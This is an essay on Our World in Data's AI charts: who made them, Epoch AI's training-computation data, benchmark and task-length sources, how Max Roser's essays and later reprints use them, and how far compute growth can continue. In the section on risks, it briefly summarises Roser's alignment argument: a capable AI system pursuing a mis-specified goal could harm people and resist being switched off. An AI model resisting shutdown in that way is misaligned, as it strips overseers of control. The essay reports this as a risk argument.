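# Charlie Giattino's Our World in Data charts and the pace of AI progress

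## Who made the charts, and from what data

Our World in Data is a free online publication that uses charts and short articles to explain large global problems such as poverty and climate change. Max Roser, now a professor at the University of Oxford, began working on it in 2011 and still edits it, according to its staff page. According to the site, researchers at Oxford contribute the content, while a non-profit called Global Change Data Lab owns and publishes the site and is funded by grants and readers' donations. Anyone may reuse the charts, even commercially, if they give credit.

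Our World in Data gathers its charts and articles on a subject into a topic page. Edouard Mathieu, Charlie Giattino, Veronika Samborska and Roser wrote the one on AI, *Artificial Intelligence*. It contains interactive charts, "data insights" (short posts, each built around one chart) and six articles published between December 2022 and January 2025. In a short introduction, they write that they expect AI to grow more powerful over the coming years and decades, and that many experts see a real chance of human-level AI within that time. They see immense potential for good and also high risks. They object that "a small group of entrepreneurs and engineers" directs the technology, and they offer the charts to help more people join the discussion.

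Mathieu, who runs the site's data and research, took questions from readers interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Mathieu (2023), in *AMA*, wrote that the site picks topics that matter to the world and have enough reliable data, and gives priority to those that others cover badly. Charts over time on the AI page need numbers that somebody has recorded for years, and in AI these are largely test scores and inputs such as computation and training data.

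### Giattino and the other authors

Giattino has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience from Duke University. An earlier staff biography at Our World in Data also records research jobs at two organisations that study AI and its consequences: the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the non-profit AI Impacts. So AI was familiar ground when he joined Our World in Data in 2020, though his first articles there were about other things, namely how to count COVID-19 infections and deaths and how many hours people work. He started as a researcher, moved to operations and then led communications until he left in 2026. GovAI's *Team* page now has him as Communications Strategist. GovAI is the same Centre for the Governance of AI, today an independent non-profit. (Lennart Heim, who helped to build the dataset behind the computation chart,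 is an adjunct fellow there.)

It is hard to find anything about AI that Giattino has published alone. His author page at Our World in Data runs from June 2020 to April 2025 and lists one AI entry, written with the three co-authors in September 2023. His recorded views on AI are therefore mostly those of the shared topic page, and some of its wording may well have come from Roser. The same complaint about a small group of technologists deciding how AI gets built appears in the summary line of a Roser essay from December 2022. Nobody outside the team can tell which sentences of the opening text are Giattino's, so quoting them as his personal forecast would be a mistake.

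Giattino has maintained the interactive chart of training computation ("compute" for short), which is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI model. Roser used a version of this chart in *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), and he writes in the essay's eighth endnote that "my colleague Charlie Giattino regularly updates the interactive version". The design was a group effort, and Roser's acknowledgments thank seven colleagues, including Giattino and Mathieu, for their comments and for help in preparing the visualizations. *History of AI and Neural Networks*, from Aurora University's Phillips Library, reproduces the essay's charts and credits the computation chart to Giattino, Mathieu and Roser.

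Giattino and Samborska wrote the other piece, a data insight on how fast training computation has grown. Samborska has a doctorate in computational neuroscience from Oxford. She joined the site in 2023 from the *Financial Times* data journalism team, and she too left in 2026.

The topic page's citation is dated 2023, but the page is older. Roser was already sending readers to a collection of AI metrics at the same address in December 2022, and Julia Broden, a data analyst, had helped with the page earlier that year. Our World in Data greatly expanded the page on 21 September 2023, announcing "key insights and 23 new charts" under the names of Giattino, Mathieu, Samborska and Roser.

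In April 2026, the site's suggested citation for its data page *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* still listed the page as part of a publication by Giattino, Mathieu, Samborska and Roser. By early November, the citation put Mathieu first and Giattino second. The site doesn't explain the change, though Giattino's departure that year is an obvious possible reason. "Giattino et al. (2023)" and "Mathieu et al. (2023)" refer to the same page.

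Mathieu joined Our World in Data in 2020 as Head of Data and spent his first couple of years leading its work on COVID-19. Since 2023 he has managed the whole team that produces charts, topic pages and data insights. He and the data scientist Lucas Rodés-Guirao are also listed on the site as managers of one of the AI charts, *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*. Giattino's only visible connection to that chart is the shared citation. Roser founded the site, co-wrote the topic page and wrote essays to accompany the charts, in which he argues that AI could change the world as much as farming or industry did.

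### Where the numbers come from

Our World in Data mostly redraws figures that others have collected. Mathieu told readers in 2023 that his team "spends heaps of time" importing data that is hard to access, poorly documented or plainly wrong in places. The team also converts units, gives variables names that a newcomer can understand, writes the explanations and publishes its code so that outsiders can check each step. But it does not run the tests or count the operations, and weaknesses in the original data will usually carry over into the chart.

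The data on computation come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development. Its database covers over 3,700 machine learning models, from the 1950s to the present, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. The chart shows the models that Epoch AI marks as notable, for instance because they improved on the state of the art or were heavily cited. Each dot is one model, placed by its date and its training computation, which Epoch AI estimates where the developer has not reported it. The dataset began with a paper by Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues (2022), who studied computation because it was easier to quantify than the other two drivers of machine learning, data and algorithms.

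The vertical axis is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers, so working out 1.5 × 2.5 + 0.3 takes two. The chart shows the total used in training, however long the training took, while the similar abbreviation FLOPS means operations per second and measures a chip's speed. Because the totals are huge, Our World in Data has often given them in petaFLOP, each equal to 10<sup>15</sup> operations. A person doing one operation every second would need about 32 million years to do one petaFLOP. Training AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off much of the current wave of AI in 2012, took 470 petaFLOP.

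PaLM, a language model that Google built in 2022, took about 2.5 billion petaFLOP to train. If a chart with an ordinary axis drew PaLM one metre above the baseline, AlexNet and every earlier model would be within about a five-thousandth of a millimetre of the baseline. The chart therefore has a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. In the version that Roser used, the grid lines are at 1, 100, 10,000 and so on. PaLM's total is roughly five million times AlexNet's, which puts it a little over three grid lines higher. A quantity that keeps multiplying by the same factor appears as a straight line, which makes it easy to see whether growth has sped up. But readers can easily underrate the gaps, since a dot slightly higher on the page may stand for ten times as much computation.

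The steepness of such a line is usually given as a doubling time, the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is *T* months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup> in *t* months. Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues found that training computation doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after deep learning took off. (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, the method behind today's AI models.) Over ten years, a doubling time of 20 months gives six doublings, or growth by a factor of 64, while a doubling time of six months gives 20 doublings, or a factor of about a million.

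*Training computation of notable AI systems has doubled every 6 months*, a data insight by Giattino and Samborska, puts the earlier doubling time at 21 months, a small difference that is to be expected because Epoch AI keeps extending the dataset. To convey the pace since then, it compares AlexNet with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which came 11 years later and used 100 million times more computation, about as much as 50,000 high-end graphics cards would perform in a year of nonstop work. Doubling every six months for 11 years would produce growth of about four million times; reaching 100 million requires a doubling time closer to five months. The six-month figure describes notable models as a group, and growth between two particular models can be faster.

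The test scores come from Douwe Kiela and colleagues, who in 2021 launched Dynabench, a platform for building benchmarks that keep changing. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks on which researchers score AI systems. The group thought models were catching up with fixed sets too quickly, and drew a chart of AI scores over time to show this. Kiela, Tristan Thrush, Kawin Ethayarajh and Amanpreet Singh updated that chart in 2023 in *Plotting Progress in AI*, on the blog of the company Contextual AI. They open by writing that AI has made relentless progress, "yet our ability to gauge these abilities has never been worse". Our World in Data used the scores to chart what AI can do, rather than to show the problem with fixed benchmarks, as Kiela and colleagues first did.

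The scores are comparable because each is measured against a human baseline, the score that people got on the same benchmark. If people averaged 90%, a model with 85% is five points below the baseline and one with 93% has passed it. On the chart the human score is always zero, and the researchers rescale the AI scores so that very different tests fit on one axis. Our World in Data then added plain names for what each test covers. It labeled MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, "Handwriting recognition", and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, "Complex reasoning". The first label is hardly open to dispute, but "Complex reasoning" is more of an interpretation, which the site chose after reviewing what the benchmark tests.

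The data on task length come from METR, a non-profit that publishes a chart of the subject and keeps it up to date, as the newsletter writer foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, rather than by a percentage score on a fixed exam. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The resulting measure, called the system's time horizon, is always given with a success rate. In a data insight of 14 May 2025, Our World in Data (2025) presented a chart of this kind for software tasks. Before 2023, the best systems could handle only tasks that take people about ten seconds, such as picking out the right file. By the spring of 2025, they managed tasks of 20 minutes or more with 80% success. Our World in Data adds that it is unclear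 how far the results carry over to other work.

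## How the charts and Max Roser's essays present AI progress, and who reuses them

Between December 2022 and March 2023, Roser published the essays that use these charts to argue that the public should take part in decisions about AI and not leave them to a few companies. He writes that the resources behind AI have grown enormously and that AI systems have begun to beat people on tests. In his view, people are bad at imagining how much the world can change in a lifetime, but many experts expect human-level AI within decades, and the results could be very good or very bad. The first essay came out within days of ChatGPT's release, and some of that essay's statements soon became outdated.

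### The argument at its strongest

In *The brief history of artificial intelligence*, Roser bases his argument on the growth of training computation, which had been exponential for decades and sped up around 2010. In March 2023, he added evidence about funding and the size of the field in Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development*. Companies invested about 30 times as much in AI in 2021 as they had eight years earlier, and the number of research publications had doubled in a decade. Because AI improved for decades while the field was small and had little funding, Roser expects it to keep improving now that the field is much larger and better funded.

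Roser next turns to test scores. He writes that no machine could reliably recognise language or images at a human level ten years earlier, but by 2022 AI systems had beaten the human score in every domain on his chart, from handwriting recognition to language understanding. He also shows nine AI-generated pictures in order of date, from a pixelated black-and-white face in 2014 to a photorealistic Pomeranian on a throne beside two tiger soldiers in 2022. AI was already helping to set air fares and to decide who got a loan or was released from jail, which suggested to Roser that it was a very general technology.

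Our World in Data published Roser's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* nine days after that essay. In it, Roser gives three reasons why people struggle to take the idea of a world transformed by AI seriously. They underestimate the speed of technological change, because for most of history the tools of a person's childhood were still in use in their old age. They first encountered the idea of intelligent machines in films, so it seems as fictional as vampires and zombies. And a future very unlike the present is hard to picture.

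Roser uses two concepts to help readers picture future AI. Human-level AI could carry out the same range of intellectual tasks as people. He thinks the comparison is useful but misleading, since a machine that matched people at everything would be far better than them at many things, and today's systems also make mistakes no person would, such as generating a picture of a horse with five legs. Transformative AI is defined by its effects. It is AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", a phrase Roser takes from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term future. The only earlier changes of that size were the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the non-profit Open Philanthropy, defined it as software that raises the growth of the world economy to 20–30% a year. AI could be transformative without being human-level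 if it were strong enough at the right things.

Roser takes his dates from forecasts. He reports Cotra's estimate of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, which she derived largely from the trend in training computation. In Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023), he adds a 2022 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when they thought there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI. Of the 356 who gave complete answers, half named a year before 2061, and 90% named one within the next 100 years.

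According to Roser's acknowledgments, Giattino calculated individual experts' timelines from the data of three surveys. He also co-wrote one of the three, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), with Zhang, Dreksler and others.

Roser sees the possible effects of AI as ranging from much better healthcare and cleaner energy to catastrophe. AI was already doing harm. The Dutch authorities had used a system that wrongly flagged an estimated 26,000 parents for benefit fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021. The extreme risk is what researchers call the alignment problem, the concern that nobody could control a powerful AI system even if it harmed people. Roser explains that a system could harm people while pursuing a goal they gave it, because nobody managed to specify everything they cared about. It wouldn't have to become self-aware and turn evil. Engineers can rule out any harm they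 foresee, but they can't foresee them all. Switching the system off may not work either. A system can't achieve its goal when it's off, so a sufficiently capable one would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

Roser then compares spending on the alignment problem with corporate investment in AI. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on the problem in 2020, while corporate investment came to $153 billion. Roser describes the second sum as more than 2,000 times larger, which is cautious, since the figures give a ratio of between about 3,000 and 15,000. The comparison is rough because Ord's figure is projected from a 2017 estimate and covers work on a single problem, whereas the $153 billion covers corporate investment in AI of every kind. Even so, quite large corrections would leave a wide gap.

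Roser ends with a political point, arguing that private companies will decide what the future of humanity looks like if the public stays out of AI. He asks for public funding, attention and engagement.

### Which steps rest on the charts

The charts support two of these steps, that inputs have grown and that AI systems have passed human scores on particular tests, but they don't show how the two are connected. In the title of the computation chart, Roser claims that AI systems became more powerful as training computation increased, but neither axis measures power. Roser explains in a note to the essay that no price index exists for the things AI companies buy, so the team adjusted the investment chart for inflation using ordinary American consumer prices. The adjusted figures show what else the money could have bought, but not how much more computing or research it paid for.

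The computation chart matters most to the argument through Cotra's forecast, which extends the same kind of trend into the future. Roser explains in the appendix to *AI timelines* that Cotra began with how much computation the human brain performs each second and combined this with several hypotheses about how much training a machine would need. One hypothesis is that training would take as much computation as a brain performs up to the age of about 32. This gave her a range for the computation needed to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020, and she then estimated when somebody could afford that much.

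The chart helps only with the affordability part. It contains no data on brains, and Cotra herself called the notion of measuring "brain computation" in this way "conceptually fraught and empirically murky". Her 2020 report gave 2050 as the central date, with 2040 and 2090 for the most aggressive and most conservative scenarios she found plausible. The 2040 in Roser's main text comes from a 2022 update to her personal forecast, which moved her central estimate to the early end of her 2020 range.

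Roser writes correctly that forecasters who rely on other considerations reach broadly similar conclusions, but this agreement is weaker support than it sounds. In November 2022, the forecasting site Metaculus also had 2040 as its even-odds date, but, as Roser points out, for a system that would have much less effect on the world than Cotra's, so the two forecasts don't confirm each other. The Metaculus date is also too unstable to rely on, since it fell from 2058 to 2040 between March and July 2022.

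A worse problem with the expert surveys is that small changes in the question produce large changes in the answer. In an earlier edition of the Grace survey, researchers gave 2061 on average as the year by which there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group, asked a logically similar question about machines that can do every occupation, gave an average of 2138. Zhang and colleagues got 2050 from people who named a year for a given probability, and 2070 from people who gave a probability for a given year. The 2022 survey also had a 17% response rate, so its respondents may not be typical, although similar surveys found only small differences in background between respondents and non-respondents.

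Roser warns readers not to overstate the surveys. He notes that experts in a technology often forecast it badly, and quotes Wilbur Wright, who predicted in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years and flew two years later. Roser concludes only that most AI researchers don't dismiss very powerful AI as fantasy. The data support that conclusion, but they are much less useful for judging whether such AI will arrive in 2040 or 2080.

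The appeal to history shows that technology has twice changed how almost everyone lives. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such a change impossible, but two cases are too few to show how likely a third is, and Roser only calls it plausible. Our World in Data's topic page uses the analogy to support taking the expectations of people who work on AI seriously, since people easily underestimate change within a lifetime. The alignment argument rests instead on reasoning about how a capable machine with a fixed goal would behave. Someone who doubts that AI systems will pursue goals so single-mindedly can accept every chart on the site and still reject that argument.

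The call for public involvement is a judgement about who ought to decide, so no chart could prove it. It is also the part of the case that depends least on the forecasts. If AI already affects who gets a loan and who leaves jail, people have a reason to want a say in it even if no system ever becomes transformative.

Some statements in the essays are out of date. In December 2022, Roser wrote that AI systems were "not yet able to produce long, coherent texts" and wondered whether an AI would one day write a bestselling novel. Less than a year later, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, described the most advanced systems as able to write "fluently and at length", though still unreliable at something as long as a novel. Roser made small changes to grammar and layout in October 2024, but his sentence about long texts was still on the page in March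 2026. His complaint that major institutions hardly mention transformative AI is also out of date, partly because a government has since held a summit on AI safety. The expert and Metaculus dates likewise reflect opinion in 2022.

### Reuse in the press, in reprints and by advocates

Writers who reuse single charts or data insights from Our World in Data mostly do so to show how fast AI is advancing. Will Henshall's *TIME* article *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (2023) makes such a claim in its headline. Its chart of training computation, apparently made for the article, credits Epoch AI via Our World in Data and keeps a note on uncertainty.

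The article contains further qualifications. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Henshall that computation would grow more slowly once extra spending brought too little improvement. Epoch AI's researchers also expected developers to run out of high-quality text by 2026, though Sevilla thought they would find ways around the shortage. The experts Henshall cites expected rapid progress "for at least the next few years". The headline, which is the part most people will have read, omits that time limit.

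Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, used the chart of test scores in making a bolder claim. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that by 2027 AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher, and adds that believing this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". The chart, credited "Graphic: Our World in Data", appears beside his remark that "we're literally running out of benchmarks". According to the caption, deep learning systems are rapidly reaching or exceeding human level in many domains. The caption has no warning that high test scores may not carry over to other work.

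Elsewhere, Aschenbrenner admits that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed" and that GPT-4 is uneven. The forecast for 2027 comes from separate estimates of growth in computation, better algorithms and fixes that make models more useful, not from the chart. Aschenbrenner uses the chart to persuade readers that progress has been fast so far, and Our World in Data's data, which run from 1998 to 2023, are enough for that. They can't show that a model is close to doing a researcher's job, because none of the tests requires doing that job.

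Human Progress, a website that collects evidence that the world is getting better, dropped a caveat most clearly. It published an excerpt from Our World in Data's *The length of software tasks AI systems can do on their own*, the short post about tasks that take people 20 minutes. The original post follows the 20-minute result with "It's unclear how much these results generalize" and a reminder that other factors, such as reliability, matter too. It suggests only after these caveats that AI systems could handle tasks of several days if the pace continues.

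Human Progress's excerpt replaces the caveat with an ellipsis and goes straight from 20 minutes to days. It also begins after the sentence that limits the chart to software-related tasks, so readers can only infer the kind of work measured from examples such as fixing bugs in code. The excerpt does keep the 80% success rate and the "if". Shortening a text is normal, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to mislead, but the excerpt was short and one more sentence would have added little length.

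Full reprints of Roser's essays, which Our World in Data's licence allows, keep more of his caveats. Freethink and SingularityHub have both published them. Freethink's reprint of *The brief history* includes Roser's warning that AI performance outside standardised tests is mixed and sometimes much worse than that of people, but it omits his notes and leaves only their numbers in the text. The missing notes include the wide range around Cotra's date and a further warning about benchmarks. Roser's statement that there are "no signs" of the trends reaching a limit soon also appears without the note in which he reports that Epoch AI's researchers expected the growth of training computation to slow, most probably in the early 2030s.

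The reprint also keeps a heading with the claim that AI's abilities in language and image recognition "are now comparable to those of humans". The current version on Our World in Data has only the more careful wording that they "have developed very rapidly". The older heading also appears in the World Economic Forum's December 2022 reprint, *How has AI developed over the years and what's next?*, so Roser probably wrote it and later removed it from the original page, which left the existing copies unchanged.

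The Forum's editors also added a summary at the top that changed the forecast. Roser had reported Cotra's estimate of a 50% probability of transformative AI by 2040. The editors wrote that "by 2040, there will likely be a transformative AI system" and attributed the prediction to Roser. The correct version is further down the same page.

In February 2023 the Forum reprinted the timelines essay too, as *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*. This time the main text kept Roser's doubts about expert forecasts and his point that the wording of a question affects the answers. The reprint dropped the appendix and notes, which gave the response rate and the 77-year gap between the answers to two similar questions. According to the summary, 90% of those working in the field believe it is "plausible" that the AI transformation could happen within 100 years. In the survey, 90%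 of 356 respondents named a year within the next century by which they saw an even chance of human-level AI. The summary is vaguer but not clearly more alarming, since calling something plausible is a weaker claim than giving it an even chance.

### Use in government

The UK government's discussion paper covers much of the same ground as Roser's essays: growing inputs, rising abilities, expert forecasts and the risk of losing control. This makes it a good test of how much policy documents draw on the charts, and it uses Our World in Data only slightly. Its most visible borrowing is the series of nine AI-generated pictures. It describes them by repeating several of Roser's sentences almost word for word, including the details about the Pomeranian and the tiger soldiers.

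The government used the pictures to support the claim that recent progress continues a longer trend in deep learning. They illustrate the trend well but don't measure it, because a single good picture doesn't show how often a system produces bad ones. They are also a slightly odd choice, since the paper elsewhere excludes image generators such as DALL·E 3 from its scope as too narrow. The paper also has a section on what AI systems still get wrong.

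The other borrowing is a footnote that cites Our World in Data's chart of the amount of data used to train AI systems, to support the statement that a language model goes through millions or billions of documents. For growth in training computation, the subject of the site's best-known AI chart, the UK government cited Sevilla and colleagues directly, which makes sense because officials who can read the original research have little need for a redrawn version.

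Giattino's work reached the same paper in another way. The paper draws on three surveys of AI researchers, including one by Zhang and colleagues, and gives the number of respondents and the response rate for each in a footnote. The footnote also mentions that critics had objected to the 17% response rate of the 2022 survey, the main survey in Roser's timelines essay.

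## What the training-computation chart can show

The training-computation chart gives a doubling time of about 20 months before 2010 and about six months since, but the earlier figure is less certain. In their 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues had only 19 models for 1952 to 2010, and their 95% interval for the doubling time was 17 to 29 months. For 2010 to 2022, they had 98 models and found a doubling time of 5.6 months, with an interval of 5.0 to 6.2. The intervals are so far apart that the acceleration itself is hardly in doubt.

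The meaning of the slope depends on which models count as notable. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it improved on the state of the art, has over 5,000 citations, has over a million monthly users, was historically significant, or was expensive to train. "Expensive" means over $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff can also add models at their discretion. These rules favour big models because a model can qualify on cost alone, and when a developer releases several sizes, Epoch AI prefers the one that used the most computation. The chart therefore records leading and well-funded projects and shows little about the typical machine learning model. Coverage before 2010 is also sparse. Epoch AI's wider database has 215 models from those years and over 3,300 from later ones, and the early entries come mainly from textbooks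 and reviews, which tend to mention systems that proved important.

### From AlexNet to PaLM

A reader can roughly check the six-month doubling time using two dots on the chart, AlexNet and PaLM. In an endnote, Roser divides PaLM's 2.5 billion petaFLOP by AlexNet's 470 petaFLOP and gets about 5.3 million. That is log<sub>2</sub>(5.3 million), or about 22.3 doublings. Over the ten years between the two systems, this gives a doubling time of 120 / 22.3, or about 5.4 months. The same endnote also gives PaLM's total as 2.7 billion petaFLOP, but using that figure would add only a tenth of a doubling.

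Growth from AlexNet to PaLM is slightly faster than the fitted trend because PaLM was further above the trend than AlexNet. The line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to notable models from 2012 to 2022 runs from about 10<sup>17</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. AlexNet used about five times the computation at the start of that line, and PaLM about 40 times the computation at the end. PaLM's larger gap comes mostly from a jump around 2015 and 2016, when large companies began to train models with roughly 100 times more computation than the existing trend suggested. Comparing a model from before that jump with a record model from after it counts the jump as part of the growth.

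Sevilla and colleagues found slower growth when they fitted lines to record-setting models alone, separately before and after the jump. The doubling time was about seven months before the jump and between about seven and a half months and a year after it, depending on how they treated two versions of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. They caution against such fits because a few extreme projects dominate them.

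Earlier estimates show how much the choice of models matters. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, used 15 systems and found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Alex Lyzhov estimated more than two years between 2018 and 2020, because GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples and to fitting one trend where there may have been two, though they aren't confident that the two trends are distinct.

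### Estimates for undisclosed models

Many of the newest dots are estimates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that American developers have not directly reported the training computation of their recent models, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withhold details that outsiders could use to work it out.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how its researchers fill the gaps. Where they know enough about a model, they count the operations. For a typical language model the formula is approximately

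*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the training computation, *N* the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* the amount of training text, counted again each time the model goes through it. The 6 arises because running a piece of text through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

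If a model's design is secret but its training hardware is known, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they probably reached. OpenAI disclosed that iGPT-L, one of its Image GPT models, took about 2,500 days of work on a V100, an Nvidia chip that can perform 125 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI assumes that the chips ran at 30% of top speed, which gives 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. At 50%, the upper end of the usual range, the estimate would be about two-thirds higher.

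When both kinds of information are missing, Epoch AI estimates computation from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known computation, then uses the curve to estimate how much computation a new model's scores would normally require. When Epoch AI checked this method on models with known totals, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. A dot placed on the chart this way also can't be evidence that more computation leads to better scores, because its height was calculated from the model's scores. Epoch AI advises researchers to leave such estimates out when they study that relationship.

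Epoch AI labels each record "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", with 90% intervals of 3, 10 and 31 times in either direction. These intervals look narrow on a logarithmic scale. But on a trend that doubles every six months, a threefold error moves a model by nearly ten months, a tenfold error (3.3 doublings) by about 20 months, and a 31-fold error by about two and a half years.

Errors of this size have little effect on the long-run trend. A doubling time of six months gives 30 doublings between 2010 and 2025. If the latest estimates were all ten times too high, there would still be nearly 27, and the doubling time would be 6.7 months. Over two years, however, there are only four doublings, and the same error could account for most of them. The chart is therefore good evidence about growth over a decade, but it can't reliably show whether growth slowed last year.

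A redesign in 2026 made it easier to tell which figures were estimates. In April, the version cited to Giattino and colleagues sorted models by domain, such as language or vision, and mentioned only that the figures came "with some uncertainty". By December, readers could colour the dots by whether the developer had reported the computation or Epoch AI had estimated it. This is an improvement, but all estimates get the same colour, whether they are careful counts from published specifications or guesses from benchmark scores.

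The site doesn't publish totals for reported and estimated figures, but a list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 indicates the balance at the frontier. Of the 33 models on the list that probably used at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, Epoch AI marked just one, Inflection-2, as directly reported. For seven others, it had the parameter count and dataset size. For eight, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave no figure and judged only that they had probably passed the threshold. The redesigned chart may count a few more models as reported, since Our World in Data uses that label whenever a developer's figure is among the sources for a model. But the great majority would still be estimates, and models without a figure have no dot on the chart.

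The uncertainty also matters to regulators, because the EU AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as a threshold for stricter rules on AI models. Epoch AI found 22 more models that it thought were below that threshold, though it couldn't confidently rule out that they were above it.

### Computation as a measure of progress

In Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), Samborska makes the fullest case for watching inputs. She argues that much recent progress came from building larger systems, and that it depended less on a long series of scientific breakthroughs than many researchers had expected. For example, early language models struggled to add three-digit numbers, while larger ones could do it easily. She adds in a note that such jumps may partly reflect how researchers score the tests, since a gradually improving skill can go unnoticed until the answers are fully correct.

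Samborska uses "scaling" to mean increasing computation, data and parameters together. Since 2010, training data has doubled about every nine to ten months and parameter counts about every year. Computation is roughly proportional to the product of the two, as in Epoch AI's formula, so their growth rates add up. If data doubles every 9.5 months and parameters every 12, computation should double every 5.3 months (1/9.5 + 1/12 = 0.19 doublings a month), which is close to the observed rate. Computation is therefore a good choice if there is room for only one chart, because it largely summarises the other two.

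Scaling laws describe how a model's performance changes regularly with its size, data or computation. They work best within a family of similar models. Epoch AI finds that across models with different designs and data, computation still correlates with benchmark scores but predicts them less well. Our World in Data's chart includes very different families, from game-playing programs to chatbots, so the higher of two neighbouring dots is not necessarily the better model.

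Critics can fairly object that computation is an input, and that spending more on something doesn't prove it has improved. Companies would be unlikely to keep paying for larger training runs if they got nothing in return, but we can't infer from their spending how much each tenfold increase in computation improves a model.

The chart understates progress in that it doesn't account for better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. Roser acknowledges this improvement in the endnote with the AlexNet calculation, where he writes that the computation needed for a given performance "has been falling exponentially". If that requirement halved every year, to take an illustrative rate, doubling computation every six months would have the same effect as doubling it every four months with no improvement in algorithms.

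Better data can have a similar effect. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its developers carefully selected and cleaned its training data. Such cases are consistent with Samborska's argument, since she accepts that scientific advances played a role, but they make it harder to say how much of the progress is due to scale.

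The chart doesn't show the size of this effect, and current figures help little. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, lists software efficiency as one of the drivers of progress but gives no growth rate for it. In a separate summary, Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. That range is too wide to use as a correction, and cheaper chips probably account for part of the fall.

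The chart also leaves out two large uses of computation, one of which is research. The original dataset covered only a model's final training run, so it missed the trial runs developers use to find out what works. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites press reports that most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went neither to training runs nor to serving users.

The other is inference, the computation a model performs when it answers a question or carries out a task. It has mattered more since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best models have since gained 14 points a year on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. Reasoning models are also trained differently, so inference can't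 account for the whole difference. Still, two models with the same training computation can now perform very differently depending on how long they run.

Inference capacity is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The training chart is still worth keeping, because extra time at inference arguably helps only if training has already made a model capable, but it would be more informative beside a chart for inference.

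### Whether growth is slowing

Roser's essay reported an expectation that the growth of training computation would slow to the pace of Moore's Law, most probably in the early 2030s. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. There was no clear sign of this slowdown by November 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the training computation of leading language models had grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval was a factor of four to six each year, or a doubling time of 6.0 to 4.6 months.

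But an average over six years could hide a recent slowdown. Epoch AI's summary, which includes data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4, a 2025 model, as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because developers may have trained larger models without disclosing it, and parts of the summary are out of date.

The main reason to expect a slowdown is that growth in training computation depends heavily on rising spending. According to the November dashboard, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance as the year before. Together, these imply 5.2-fold annual growth in training computation, almost exactly the observed rate. If spending stopped rising, better chips alone would double training computation only about every 20 months, the pace before 2010.

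Spending can't rise this fast for long. Roser cites an estimate of $9 million to $23 million for training PaLM in 2022. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year, training a comparable leading model in 2030 would cost between $200 billion and $500 billion. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year.

The length of training runs is another limit. Developers have been making runs about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that the longest could last a year by around 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036. The researchers consider runs longer than a year unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training computation would drop from five times a year to about 3.6 times, or a doubling every six and a half months, so this limit alone would not bring back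 the old pace.

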